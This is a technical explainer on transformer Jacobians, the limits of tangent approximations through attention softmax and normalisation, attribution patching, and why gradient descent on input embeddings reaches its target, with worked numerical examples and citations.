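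Training produces most of this narrowing. OLMo's effective rank between the first and last layers fell from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42 at the end of pretraining.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that of Llama's 4,096 input directions, "only about seven survive end-to-end". This is too strong, because a low effective rank means only that a few directions dominate the response. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has an effective rank of about 20 and a stable rank of about 2, but all 100 directions affect the output, and the weaker ones have a tenth of the effect of the strongest. Gradient descent may still be able to use the weaker directions, though more slowly.

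The narrowing also depends on how a layer turns one direction into another, which its eigenvalues don't measure. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Replacing the 10 with 0 makes both singular values 1 without changing the eigenvalues. Fernando and Guitchounts similarly removed part of every layer's Jacobian in Llama, which raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling that part instead lowered the effective rank to 2.5. They write that the removal largely dissolves the bottleneck, but 45.4 is still small compared with the maximum possible rank of 4,096.

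These Jacobians leave out how a change at one token affects the others, which is an important limitation for input optimisation. The researchers computed each one by passing a single hidden state through an isolated copy of the layer, with no other tokens present. Softmax over one item always gives it a weight of 1, so the attention weights can't respond to changes in the input. The Jacobians do include the true derivatives of normalisation and the activation functions, but they could still differ a lot from the Jacobian of the same model on a full prompt.

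Fernando and Guitchounts point out that Golden also found very low ranks, with stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B. The two results may have a common cause, but a low-rank detached Jacobian doesn't imply a low-rank ordinary one. Consider the function

G(x₁, x₂) = (x₁·x₁, x₂·x₁)

and treat the first factor in each product as a gate. At (2, 1) the gates are 2 and 1. Freezing them gives the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), which reproduces the output (4, 2) and has rank one. The true Jacobian has rows (4, 0) and (1, 2) and has rank two. The frozen matrix suggests that changing x₂ has no effect, when in fact raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the second output by 0.2.

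In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary Jacobians from a middle layer to the last layer in four open models. Their prompts included Wikipedia articles, Python code, mathematics and news. They compared the 100 largest singular values of the individual Jacobians with those of the average Jacobian, and found that the average can differ greatly from the individual Jacobians. For example, a function with slope 2 at one input and −2 at another has an average slope of zero, which is not its slope at either input.

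### Jacobians averaged over many inputs

Several interpretability methods nevertheless use averaged Jacobians, since they look for behaviour that many inputs share. The relation maps of *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* are an early example. If s is the hidden state of a subject, such as a musician, and F(s) is the hidden state from which the model predicts the instrument, the tangent approximation around one subject s₀ is

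F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b,

where W is the Jacobian of F at s₀ and b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. Averaging W and b over a few subjects gives the map for the whole relation.

The map predicted the objects well for some relations and badly for others, even where the model itself answered correctly. It also needed a scaling factor β, giving βWs + b, whereas an accurate tangent approximation would not need one. The averaged slope was evidently the wrong size for changes as large as the distance between two subjects, even where its direction was useful. Faithfulness, the usual score for these maps, depends only on whether the map and the model rank the same token first, so a map can score well despite a sizeable error in the hidden state.

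Later work has applied the same method to other relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that multiplying by the average Jacobian without adding b worked nearly as well as the full affine map for morphological relations, which link different forms of a word. The experiments covered only GPT-J and Llama-7b. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) added arithmetic relations, including 50 on addition and subtraction, and used the Jacobian maps as a baseline when trying to compress many relations into one smaller model.

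The "J-space" is a more recent use of averaged Jacobians. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took the ordinary Jacobian of the final hidden states with respect to a hidden state at an earlier layer. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying a hidden state by its layer's matrix, then applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix, gives a ranked list of tokens that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

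Each vocabulary token corresponds to one direction in the layer's hidden states, and the J-space consists of all weighted sums of a small number of these directions, with non-negative weights. It is built from Jacobians with respect to intermediate hidden states, not input embeddings. The method also multiplies the averaged Jacobian by the whole hidden state, whereas a tangent approximation multiplies a Jacobian by a small change and adds the result to a known output.

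Averaging favours some directions over others. Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength of a direction v in the averaged matrix J̄ is a product of three numbers:

‖J̄v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the response to a change along v. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that response is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). If a change along v moves the output by one unit in half of all prompts and one unit in the opposite direction in the other half, then a is 1, ρ_c is 0, and the averaged matrix shows no effect.

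Such a direction could still be useful for input optimisation, because the response on any single prompt is strong and predictable. Gradient descent doesn't need the response to be the same at other inputs, since it uses the Jacobian at the current embeddings and computes a new gradient after every step.

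## How do softmax and normalisation limit the linear approximation?

A transformer's Jacobian changes with the input because the activation functions in the feed-forward layers, normalisation, and the softmax that sets the attention weights are nonlinear. Normalisation and the attention softmax have simple derivatives, which we can use to work out where the tangent approximation fails. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities has the same derivative but limits the approximation far less.

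### The derivative of softmax

Softmax turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives log pᵢ = sᵢ − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to sⱼ is exp(sⱼ)/Z, which is just pⱼ, so

∂(log pᵢ)/∂sⱼ = δᵢⱼ − pⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by pᵢ gives the derivative of the weight itself:

∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ = pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ), or in matrix form diag(p) − ppᵀ.

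Here diag(p) is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of the Jacobian adds up to zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

With two items whose weights are p and 1 − p, every entry of the softmax Jacobian is p(1 − p) or its negative, and the largest singular value is 2p(1 − p). This is ½ when the weights are equal and approaches zero as either weight approaches 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that ½ is the upper bound for any number of items, so the weights never change by more than half as much as the scores. Earlier analyses typically used a bound of 1.

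At most inputs, softmax is less sensitive than that. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian lies between b and a(1 − a + b), where a is the largest weight and b is the second largest. For weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it lies between 0.01 and about 0.03.

### Two routes through an attention head

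An attention head's output at one position is o = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ, and its scores are sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d. A change in the query q alters the weights but not the values. By the derivation above, the weight pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(kᵢ − k̄)/√d, where k̄ = Σⱼ pⱼkⱼ is the average key. The output therefore changes at the rate

∂o/∂q = (1/√d) Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ(kᵢ − k̄)ᵀ = Cov_p(v, k)/√d.

Cov_p(v, k) is the covariance between values and keys when we draw tokens with probabilities p. It is large when the tokens that receive attention have different keys and their values vary with those keys. It is zero if one token has all the weight or if all the values are the same.

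An input embedding thus acts on the output both through the values and through the choice of where to attend. The derivatives for a single token j are

∂o/∂vⱼ = pⱼI and ∂o/∂kⱼ = pⱼ(vⱼ − o)qᵀ/√d.

When one token j has almost all the attention weight, the output o is nearly equal to its value vⱼ, so small changes to its key have almost no effect on o. Small changes to the query, or to the other tokens' keys or values, also have little effect. In such a head, freezing the attention weights, as the detached Jacobian does, gives nearly the true derivative.

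### A head with two keys

Take a head with two tokens whose values are 1 and 0. Its output is then the weight on the first token, which depends only on the gap g between the two scores:

o = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), with derivative o(1 − o).

At a gap of 2, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the derivative is 0.105. Closing the gap would lower the output by 0.381. The tangent approximation gives a drop of 0.210, which is too small but the right order of magnitude.

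At a gap of 10, the derivative is about 0.000045, so the linear approximation predicts that closing the gap will lower the output by about 0.00045. The actual drop is 0.5, about 1,100 times larger. The table shows the weight on the second token as the gap closes.

| Gap | True weight on the second token | Tangent taken at a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00014 |
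| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00027 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.00041 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

A saturated head therefore looks linear for small changes in the scores, but the tangent predicts the effect of larger changes poorly. Down to a gap of 5, the tangent is wrong by less than 0.01, but only because the output hardly moves, and at a gap of 5 it already misses about 97% of the true change. By the rule in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the flat stretch ends and a small weight α becomes large only once the scores have changed by about log(1/α). Here α is 0.000045, so the scores must change by about 10.

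Saturation also slows gradient descent. Suppose we want an output of 0.5, use the loss ½(o − 0.5)², and optimise the gap directly with a step size of 1. The first step from a gap of 10 reduces it by about 0.00002. The gap takes about 44,000 steps to fall from 10 to 2, then only about 50 more to reach 0.2. In a real model, the optimiser may not need to change this head's attention weights, since it can change the value of the token that already has most of the weight, or work through other heads.

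### Evidence from attribution patching

Interpretability researchers have had the same problem when looking for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace a single activation with its value from another prompt, and measure how the output changes. This takes a forward pass for every activation tested, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

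Attribution patching replaces these measurements with the same kind of first-order estimate that *HotFlip* uses for token swaps. For an old activation a, a new activation a′ and a measured quantity L, it is

(a′ − a)ᵀ ∂L/∂a.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, tested how well the estimate finds the activations with the largest true effects. They used Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and measured effects on the log-probability of the correct next token. One pair of prompts asked which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, another tested whether the model could tell who received a drink, and a third consisted of unrelated text. They also used larger sets of prompt pairs, including one of 120 pairs built from six names.

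Attribution patching did better than every other fast method tested, so the linear approximation is often useful even when an activation is replaced entirely. But it gave low ranks to many queries and keys whose true effects were large. In the 12-billion-parameter model on the Barcelona prompts, replacing many of these queries and keys substantially changed an attention weight. We would expect this if the head was saturated on one prompt but not on the other.

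The correction is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, Kramár and colleagues combine the new query with the old keys, calculate the resulting weights p′, and estimate the effect as

(p′ − p)ᵀ ∂L/∂p.

In the two-key example, this gives the exact weight change of 0.5. Corrections for all the queries and keys together took less compute than two forward passes and removed many of the misses. The study compared only the ranks of effects, not their sizes, so the results don't show how large the tangent's error typically is.

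The gradient with respect to a score can also be near zero when no single token dominates. Suppose two tokens have the same value and half the weight each. Lowering one score shifts its weight to the other token, and the output stays the same. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it makes the gradient with respect to the score small even where the gradient with respect to the weight is large. In this example, the linear approximation stays accurate however far one score falls, as long as the other is fixed. It fails if both scores fall far enough for a third token to take most of the weight.

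Another remedy is to average the gradient along a straight path from the old activation to the new one. With a gap of 10, averaging the derivative at gaps of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 predicts a change of 0.25, half the true change, because most of these points lie on the flat stretch. *EAP-GP* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by choosing a path that avoids regions with almost no gradient.

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the linear approximation's error arises downstream of the patched component. They write the error as ½δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output through the rest of the network. In three model families, this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based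 only on the curvature at the patched component gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

This is good evidence against local fixes for neurons, but weaker evidence about attention. Their argument relies on the local curvature of a neuron's activation function. The softmax correction of Kramár and colleagues doesn't use local curvature, because it computes the new attention weights exactly.

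Zhang and Wang add the second-order term to the estimate, which takes one extra backward pass. Splitting the change into five smaller ones and correcting each reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. Splitting is essential when a head is saturated, because the second derivative is then as small as the first. At a gap of 10, a single second-order estimate of the change is 0.0027, while five second-order steps give 0.45, close to the true 0.5. Gradient descent also recomputes the derivative at each step, but it has no fixed endpoint, and its steps are tiny where the softmax is flat.

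*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a few effects exactly and tests whether the errors in their estimates can be used to improve the other estimates.

How much this matters for input optimisation depends on whether the optimised changes work by redirecting attention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing a whole hidden state still had 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect didn't depend on redirecting attention. But when replacements along learned directions had effects that bypassed the expected route, those effects ran largely through the attention weights at the position that produces the answer. Input optimisation also searches for changes that work, so it may exploit attention in the same way, though that experiment did not optimise input embeddings.

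### How steep attention can be

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a differentiable function, the smallest such L is the supremum of the Jacobian's largest singular value over all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no such constant over all possible inputs, because its Jacobian can be arbitrarily large.

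Their proof uses an input where one token is the zero vector. A version with one-number tokens is enough to follow it. Let the tokens be x₁ = 0, x₂ = c and x₃ = −c, let the scores for the first position be x₁xⱼ, and let the values be the tokens themselves. All three scores are zero, so each token has a weight of ⅓. The derivative of the first output with respect to x₁ is the variance of the tokens plus x₁'s own weight:

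∂o₁/∂x₁ = 2c²/3 + ⅓.

This is 1 for c = 1 and 67 for c = 10. It has no upper limit, since c can be as large as we like.

The slope is this steep only near x₁ = 0. With c = 10, moving x₁ from 0 to 0.1 raises the output to 5.8, while the tangent predicts 6.7. At x₁ = 0.5 the output is 9.9, while the tangent predicts 33.5, because the softmax has saturated on the token with value 10 and the output can hardly rise further. The tangent at x₁ = 0 therefore overestimates the change in output, whereas a tangent taken inside a saturated region underestimates it.

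The example also limits Yudin and colleagues' conclusion that gradients vanish for uniform as well as concentrated attention. With n equal weights, the softmax Jacobian's singular values are at most 1/n, so each score has little effect in a long text. But changing one query can change all n scores at once. In the example, attention is exactly uniform, and the slope can still be arbitrarily steep.

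Attention does have a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, and in a transformer they are, because normalisation comes before it. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give a bound for a sequence of n tokens with vectors no longer than R. For the masked attention in language models it is

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices with the factor 1/√d, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. For long vectors the bound grows like R²√n.

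Castin and colleagues tested how close real text comes to this worst case by measuring the largest singular value for attention layers of BERT and GPT-2, on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. On this text, it grew roughly as n^¼ in BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2. Inputs constructed to be difficult gave the worst-case growth of √n. The pretrained GPT-2 could exceed that rate on ordinary text, apparently because the vectors after normalisation tended to be longer in longer sequences. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed R.

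They also consider what happens when all the token vectors get longer while their directions stay the same. Unless two tokens tie for the highest score, each softmax saturates, and only the part of the Jacobian that passes through the values remains. Its largest singular value levels off at no more than ‖V‖√n, however long the vectors become. Longer vectors therefore increase the steepest possible slope but make the function flatter at most inputs. They call this limit oversimplified because real attention usually has more than one sizeable weight per position.

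Yudin and colleagues give a newer bound that uses the attention weights at the input in question:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖).

P is the matrix of attention weights, pᵢ is its i-th row, and X holds the token vectors. The term with P describes how the input affects the output through the values. The rest describes the effect through changes in the attention weights, and it shrinks when every position concentrates its attention on one token. The accompanying tests used image models, not language models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that known bounds for attention grow with sequence length and input size.

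None of these results directly bounds the error of the tangent approximation. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the true and predicted changes over a step δ are each at most L‖δ‖, so the error is at most 2L‖δ‖. This bound shrinks only in proportion to the step, so to guarantee that the error shrinks faster, we need a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes.

Two papers bound derivatives with respect to the weights rather than the inputs. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, study a one-layer model in which every token vector has length at most 1. The derivative with respect to the attention weight matrix contains the softmax-weighted covariance of the tokens, and this covariance has norm at most 1 for any sequence length. They also show that, close to random initialisation, the error of a linear approximation in the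 weights falls like 1/√m, where m is the number of heads. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) proves that attention is smooth in its weights, with bounded derivatives when the weights and inputs are bounded.

These results concern linearity in the weights, which input optimisation keeps fixed, so they don't show how linear the model is in its embeddings. For example, the function w·sin(x) is exactly linear in the weight w but nonlinear in the input x.

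### The derivative of normalisation

RMSNorm, the version of normalisation that only rescales, divides a vector x of D numbers by its root mean square. Leaving out the learned gain, which multiplies each output by a constant, this gives

y = √D x/‖x‖.

The derivative of ‖x‖ with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/‖x‖, so by the quotient rule

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = √D (δᵢⱼ/‖x‖ − xᵢxⱼ/‖x‖³), or J = (√D/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²).

As *Chaos in reason* (2026) explains, the matrix in brackets removes the part of any change that lies along x, and the factor in front divides what remains by the size of x. So changes along x have no effect, and sensitivity to other changes falls as x grows.

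RMSNorm without its learned scale maps x = (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13). Doubling x to (6, 8) gives the same output. A small change perpendicular to x moves the output by 0.28 times the size of that change at (3, 4), but by only 0.14 times at (6, 8).

The tangent is accurate as long as the change is small compared with the vector x. If a perpendicular change is a tenth as long as x, the error is about 5% of the predicted change. If it is as long as x, the error is about 41%. Lengthening x therefore keeps the tangent accurate over a larger distance but weakens the gradient, so a step size is meaningful only relative to the length of the vector it changes.

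Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect either. Real implementations also add a small constant under the square root, so changes along x have a tiny effect instead of none, as the exact formula in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) implies.

The normalisation step is insensitive to these directions, but the model as a whole is not. In most current designs, the skip connection carries the original vector around the normalised branch. Doubling a hidden state leaves the branch's output unchanged, so that output is half as large relative to the vector it is added to. This changes the direction of the sum, which affects later layers.

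Some tokens develop hidden states with very large entries, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* shows that this reduces the gradient that normalisation passes back to earlier layers. Normalisation amplifies the gradient when the hidden state is very small. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026), which computes these derivatives by hand to adapt models, caps this amplification for tokens with unusually small hidden states, such as the beginning-of-sequence token at some layers of OLMo 2.

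Treating the divisor as a constant gives the same output but a different derivative. *Transforming Rank* (2026) uses this as a control, since it keeps the scaling but drops the projection that removes changes along x. For large changes to x, this incorrect derivative can predict the change in output better than the true one. If x moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3), its length stays the same, so a constant divisor predicts the output change of (0.28, −0.28) exactly, while the true tangent predicts (0.32, −0.24). An earlier guide to attribution patching recommended fixing the divisor because the old and new activations often have similar lengths but different directions. Kramár and colleagues thought this would probably help when replacing whole hidden states, but left testing it to future work.

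### The output softmax

When the target is a next-token distribution, the model's last step is another softmax. It saturates just as attention does, but cross-entropy loss cancels the effect. For logits z, predicted probabilities p and target probabilities y, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ.

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, as in the softmax derivation, so the gradient of the loss is p − y. Differentiating again gives diag(p) − ppᵀ. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)u is the variance of the entries of u under the probabilities p. The loss is therefore convex in the logits, so any local minimum is a global one.

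Suppose there are two tokens and the wrong one leads by 10 logits. The correct token's probability is 0.000045, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its logit is −0.99995, close to the limit of −1. If the loss were half the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot target, summed over both tokens, the gradient would be about −0.00009, roughly 11,000 times smaller. Cross-entropy avoids this small gradient because its derivative with respect to the correct token's probability p is −1/p, which cancels the factor of p in the derivative of softmax.

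The tangent is also accurate over a much greater distance. Closing the gap of 10 logits reduces the loss from 10.00 to 0.69, a fall of 9.31. The tangent predicts a fall of 10.00, which is about 7% too large. For the attention head with the same gap, the tangent is wrong by a factor of about 1,100.

The loss is convex in the logits but need not be convex in the input embeddings, because the logits are a nonlinear function of the embeddings. The gradient at the logits, p − y, is backpropagated through the output matrix, then the final normalisation, which removes the component along the last hidden state, and then every attention layer. A confidently wrong prediction gives a large gradient at the logits, but little of it may reach an embedding whose influence depends on changing where a saturated attention head attends.

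## Why does gradient descent on the input often reach its target?

Saturated attention heads can block most of the gradient, yet experimenters often bring the loss close to zero. Pena reports this for two pretrained models in the blog post *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* and proposes an explanation that does not depend on near-linearity.

### Pena's experiments

The first model was ModernBERT-large, which fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. Pena started from the prompt "The animal that says bark is a ____". The target was the model's prediction for the same prompt with "neigh" in place of "bark". He then used Adam to adjust the input embeddings to reduce the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the target. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match, and it has the same gradient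 as cross-entropy.

The KL divergence quickly approached zero. After 500 steps, the embedding of "bark" had moved about 0.8, and "bark" and "neigh" are about 2.5 apart. It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine similarity between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3, so it had gone about a tenth of the way (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, out of 2.5). After 10,000 steps, the nearest token to the embedding was still "bark".

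Replacing "bark" with "neigh" would have reached the target exactly, so gradient descent found a different input with almost the same effect. It isn't clear how much closer that input was to the original prompt, because the figure of 0.8 is for one token and the others could move too. If all seven words of the prompt had moved by 0.8, the total distance would have been about 2.1, not much less than 2.5.

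Pena repeated the experiment on 64 examples. The total distance the embeddings moved typically levelled off as the KL divergence approached zero. He then replaced the starting embeddings with random vectors drawn from an ellipsoid fitted to the model's token embeddings. The runs still converged, and no vector moved far enough to change its nearest token.

The second model was Llama-3.2-1B, a decoder-only transformer. Pena used 64 random sequences of varying lengths, with the model's prediction after "The animal that says 'neigh' is a" as the target. The mean KL divergence fell below 0.01 in fewer than 1,000 steps. KL divergence is never negative, so no single example can have been above 0.64 at that point.

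Nearly all coordinates of the Llama embeddings moved by less than 0.02. Each embedding has 2,048 coordinates, so a token could still have moved by up to about 0.9 in total. The movements were also small compared with the typical distance between two real tokens, which is better evidence that they were short. Some vectors nevertheless ended up with a different nearest token, which Pena couldn't explain. Perhaps a random vector is almost equally far from many tokens, so a very short move can change which one is nearest.

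These experiments show that the loss fell but not why. Pena didn't measure the Jacobian, how much it changed during optimisation, or the error of the tangent approximation. *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* doesn't give the learning rate, because the printed code leaves out the line that sets up Adam. This makes the distances harder to interpret, since the learning rate limits how far Adam can move each coordinate in a given number of steps. The Llama code also adds a penalty, with an unstated weight, on the average absolute size of the embeddings, and this penalty may have caused some of the movement.

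### Gradient descent on a linear model

Suppose a model is exactly affine, F(x) = Jx + b. A gradient step changes the input by −ηJᵀr, so the residual changes from r to r − ηJJᵀr. If rᵢ is the part of the residual along the output direction with singular value σᵢ, each step gives

rᵢ → (1 − ησᵢ²) rᵢ.

This part shrinks only if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so the step size must be below 2/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value.

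Take a model with two inputs and two outputs, where the first output is 10 times the first input and the second is 0.1 times the second input. The singular values are 10 and 0.1, so η must be below 2/10² = 0.02. Suppose both inputs are too high by 1. The residual is (10, 0.1), and the loss is ½(100 + 0.01) = 50.005.

With η = 0.01, the two factors are 0 and 0.9999. The first step corrects the first input completely and reduces the loss by 99.99%, to 0.005, even though the second input hardly changes. The second input is still too high by 0.9999, and halving that error takes about 6,900 steps.

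If the output errors are equal instead, with a residual of (1, 1), the inputs are too high by 0.1 and 10. The first step then removes only half the loss, and halving the remainder takes about 3,500 steps. Poor conditioning therefore slows the decrease in loss only if a substantial part of the residual lies along a weak direction. When the input is wrong by similar amounts in all directions, most of the residual lies along the strong directions, so the loss falls quickly at first. This may be why input optimisation can work despite the very unequal singular values that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama.

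Linearity ensures that gradient descent with a small enough step approaches the lowest possible loss, but that loss need not be zero. The function F(x) = (x, x) is linear, but it can't produce the target (1, 0). The best input is ½, which gives a loss of ¼. Near-linearity would therefore explain why gradient descent doesn't get stuck at a poor local minimum, but not why some input matches the target.

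### Success without linearity

Gradient descent can also succeed when the tangent approximation is poor. Take

F(x) = 3x + 2 sin x,

whose slope varies between 1 and 5. Suppose we start at x = 0, where the slope is 5, and want an output of 28.9, which is the value of F at x = 10. The tangent at the start predicts 50 there. By the mean value theorem, each gradient step multiplies the residual by

1 − ηF′(x)F′(c),

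where c is a point between the old and new inputs. The product of the two slopes is between 1 and 25. With η = 0.05, the factor is therefore between −0.25 and 0.95, so the residual shrinks by at least 5% at every step, whatever the starting point.

This works because the slope never gets close to zero. The same idea applies to any number of inputs and outputs. Let r₀ be the initial residual, and suppose that for some σ > 0,

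‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ‖r‖

at every input within distance ‖r₀‖/σ of the start. Then gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, reaches the target without leaving that region.

To see why, note that gradient flow moves the input at the velocity −Jᵀr. By the chain rule the residual then changes at the rate −JJᵀr, so its length changes at the rate

d‖r‖/dt = −‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖ ≤ −σ‖Jᵀr‖.

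The input moves at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, so each unit of distance reduces ‖r‖ by at least σ. Since ‖r‖ starts at ‖r₀‖, the path can't be longer than ‖r₀‖/σ. For example, if ‖r₀‖ = 2 and σ = 4, there is a solution within distance 0.5 of the start. The Jacobian can change a lot along the way, as long as Jᵀr doesn't get too small relative to r.

For the squared loss, this is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL, with μ = σ². *Fit without fear* (2021) traces it to a 1963 paper by Polyak and notes that Łojasiewicz independently studied a more general version. For other losses with a minimum of zero, such as KL divergence, the same argument limits the path length to √(2L₀/μ), where L₀ is the initial loss. Neither limit applies directly to Pena's runs, because Adam doesn't follow the gradient exactly.

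Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove a version for gradient descent with finite steps in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020). Let C be the Lipschitz constant of F, and let β bound how fast its Jacobian changes. Gradient descent converges if the step size is at most 1/(C² + β‖r₀‖) and the condition holds within distance 2C‖r₀‖/σ² of the start. That distance is 2C/σ times the one for gradient flow, or 200 times if C = 10 and σ = 0.1. They also point out that no solution can be closer to the start than ‖r₀‖/C, because the output can't change fast enough.

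Liu and colleagues developed this theory to explain training, where the unknowns are the weights. The convergence theorem holds for any sufficiently smooth function, so we can also apply it to input embeddings. However, the paper's proof that wide networks satisfy the condition does not apply to inputs, because it assumes random rather than trained weights and uses the fact that very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights.

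We can check the condition along the path of a particular run by recording the ratio ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖ at every step. With the squared loss, this is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the residual. Gradient descent already computes both, so recording the ratio takes little extra computation. This checks only the inputs the run visits, not the whole region the theorem covers, but a ratio that stays well above zero would explain why that run succeeded.

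Liu and colleagues also state that a nearly constant Jacobian isn't necessary for fast convergence. Their example is a wide network with a nonlinear output layer. Its Jacobian with respect to the weights generally isn't close to constant, but the network still satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition near its random starting point, provided the slope of the output function stays away from zero.

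The term for training in which the Jacobian does stay nearly constant is lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that it occurs when

‖r₀‖ · ‖H‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1, where H contains the second derivatives of the model. For F(x) = x² at x = 1, both the slope and the second derivative are 2. If the target is 1.1, the ratio is 0.05, and the slope hardly changes before the output reaches the target. If the target is 9, the ratio is 4 and the slope triples along the way. Gradient descent with small steps reaches both targets, but only the first run is lazy.

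Chizat and colleagues attribute lazy training to the scale of a model's output more than to its number of parameters. If we multiply the output by a large number, a tiny change in the weights is enough to reach the target, so the Jacobian changes little. They also found that convolutional image networks performed worse when trained lazily, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. They were measuring accuracy on new images, which input optimisation doesn't need. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise defines the linear regime in terms of the weights, not the inputs.

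### Equations and unknowns

More inputs can remove a local minimum without making a function any more linear. For F(x) = x³ − 3x with a target of 3, gradient descent with small steps from x = −2 moves x up to −1, where the output is 2 and the slope is zero. It stops there with a loss of ½, even though an input of about 2.10 would reach the target.

Now add a second input:

F(x, y) = x³ − 3x + y.

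The slope with respect to y is always 1, so the convergence condition holds everywhere with σ = 1. At (−1, 0), gradient descent can increase y to 1 and reach the target. The function is just as curved in x as before, but gradient descent can no longer get stuck.

A transformer's input also has many more adjustable numbers than are needed to match a single prediction. If each hidden state has d numbers, matching the final hidden state at one position gives d equations, while a prompt of T tokens has T·d unknowns. For the ten-token GPT-2 prompt, that is 768 equations in 7,680 unknowns, so the solutions typically form a large continuous set instead of isolated points.

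Matching the next-token probabilities doesn't require more than d equations, even though the vocabulary is much larger than d, because every logit is a function of the same d numbers in the final hidden state. In *grad bottleneck 2B*, a set of language models for studying this restriction, 95–99% of the gradient's norm reportedly disappears when the gradient passes back from the logits to the hidden state. To first order, the lost part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in the hidden state can produce.

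In practice, far fewer than d equations may matter. If the target gives 99% of the probability to "horse" and four other words, the KL divergence can be very small once the model gets those five probabilities about right and distributes the small remainder among the other tokens roughly as the target does.

Extra unknowns can also improve conditioning. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with random matrices. In a square 768 × 768 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, the largest singular value is typically thousands of times the smallest. In a 768 × 7,680 matrix, the ratio is only about 2. But a trained transformer's Jacobian isn't a random matrix, and ten tokens may affect the output in much the same few directions as one token. In that case, adding tokens adds unknowns without making the weak output directions easier to reach.

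Counting unknowns and equations also doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. The equation x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = −1 has no real solution, however large n is. In Pena's "bark" example, we know a solution exists because the target came from a prompt of the same form. This is less certain in the Llama experiment, because the random sequences had various lengths and the target came from one sentence.

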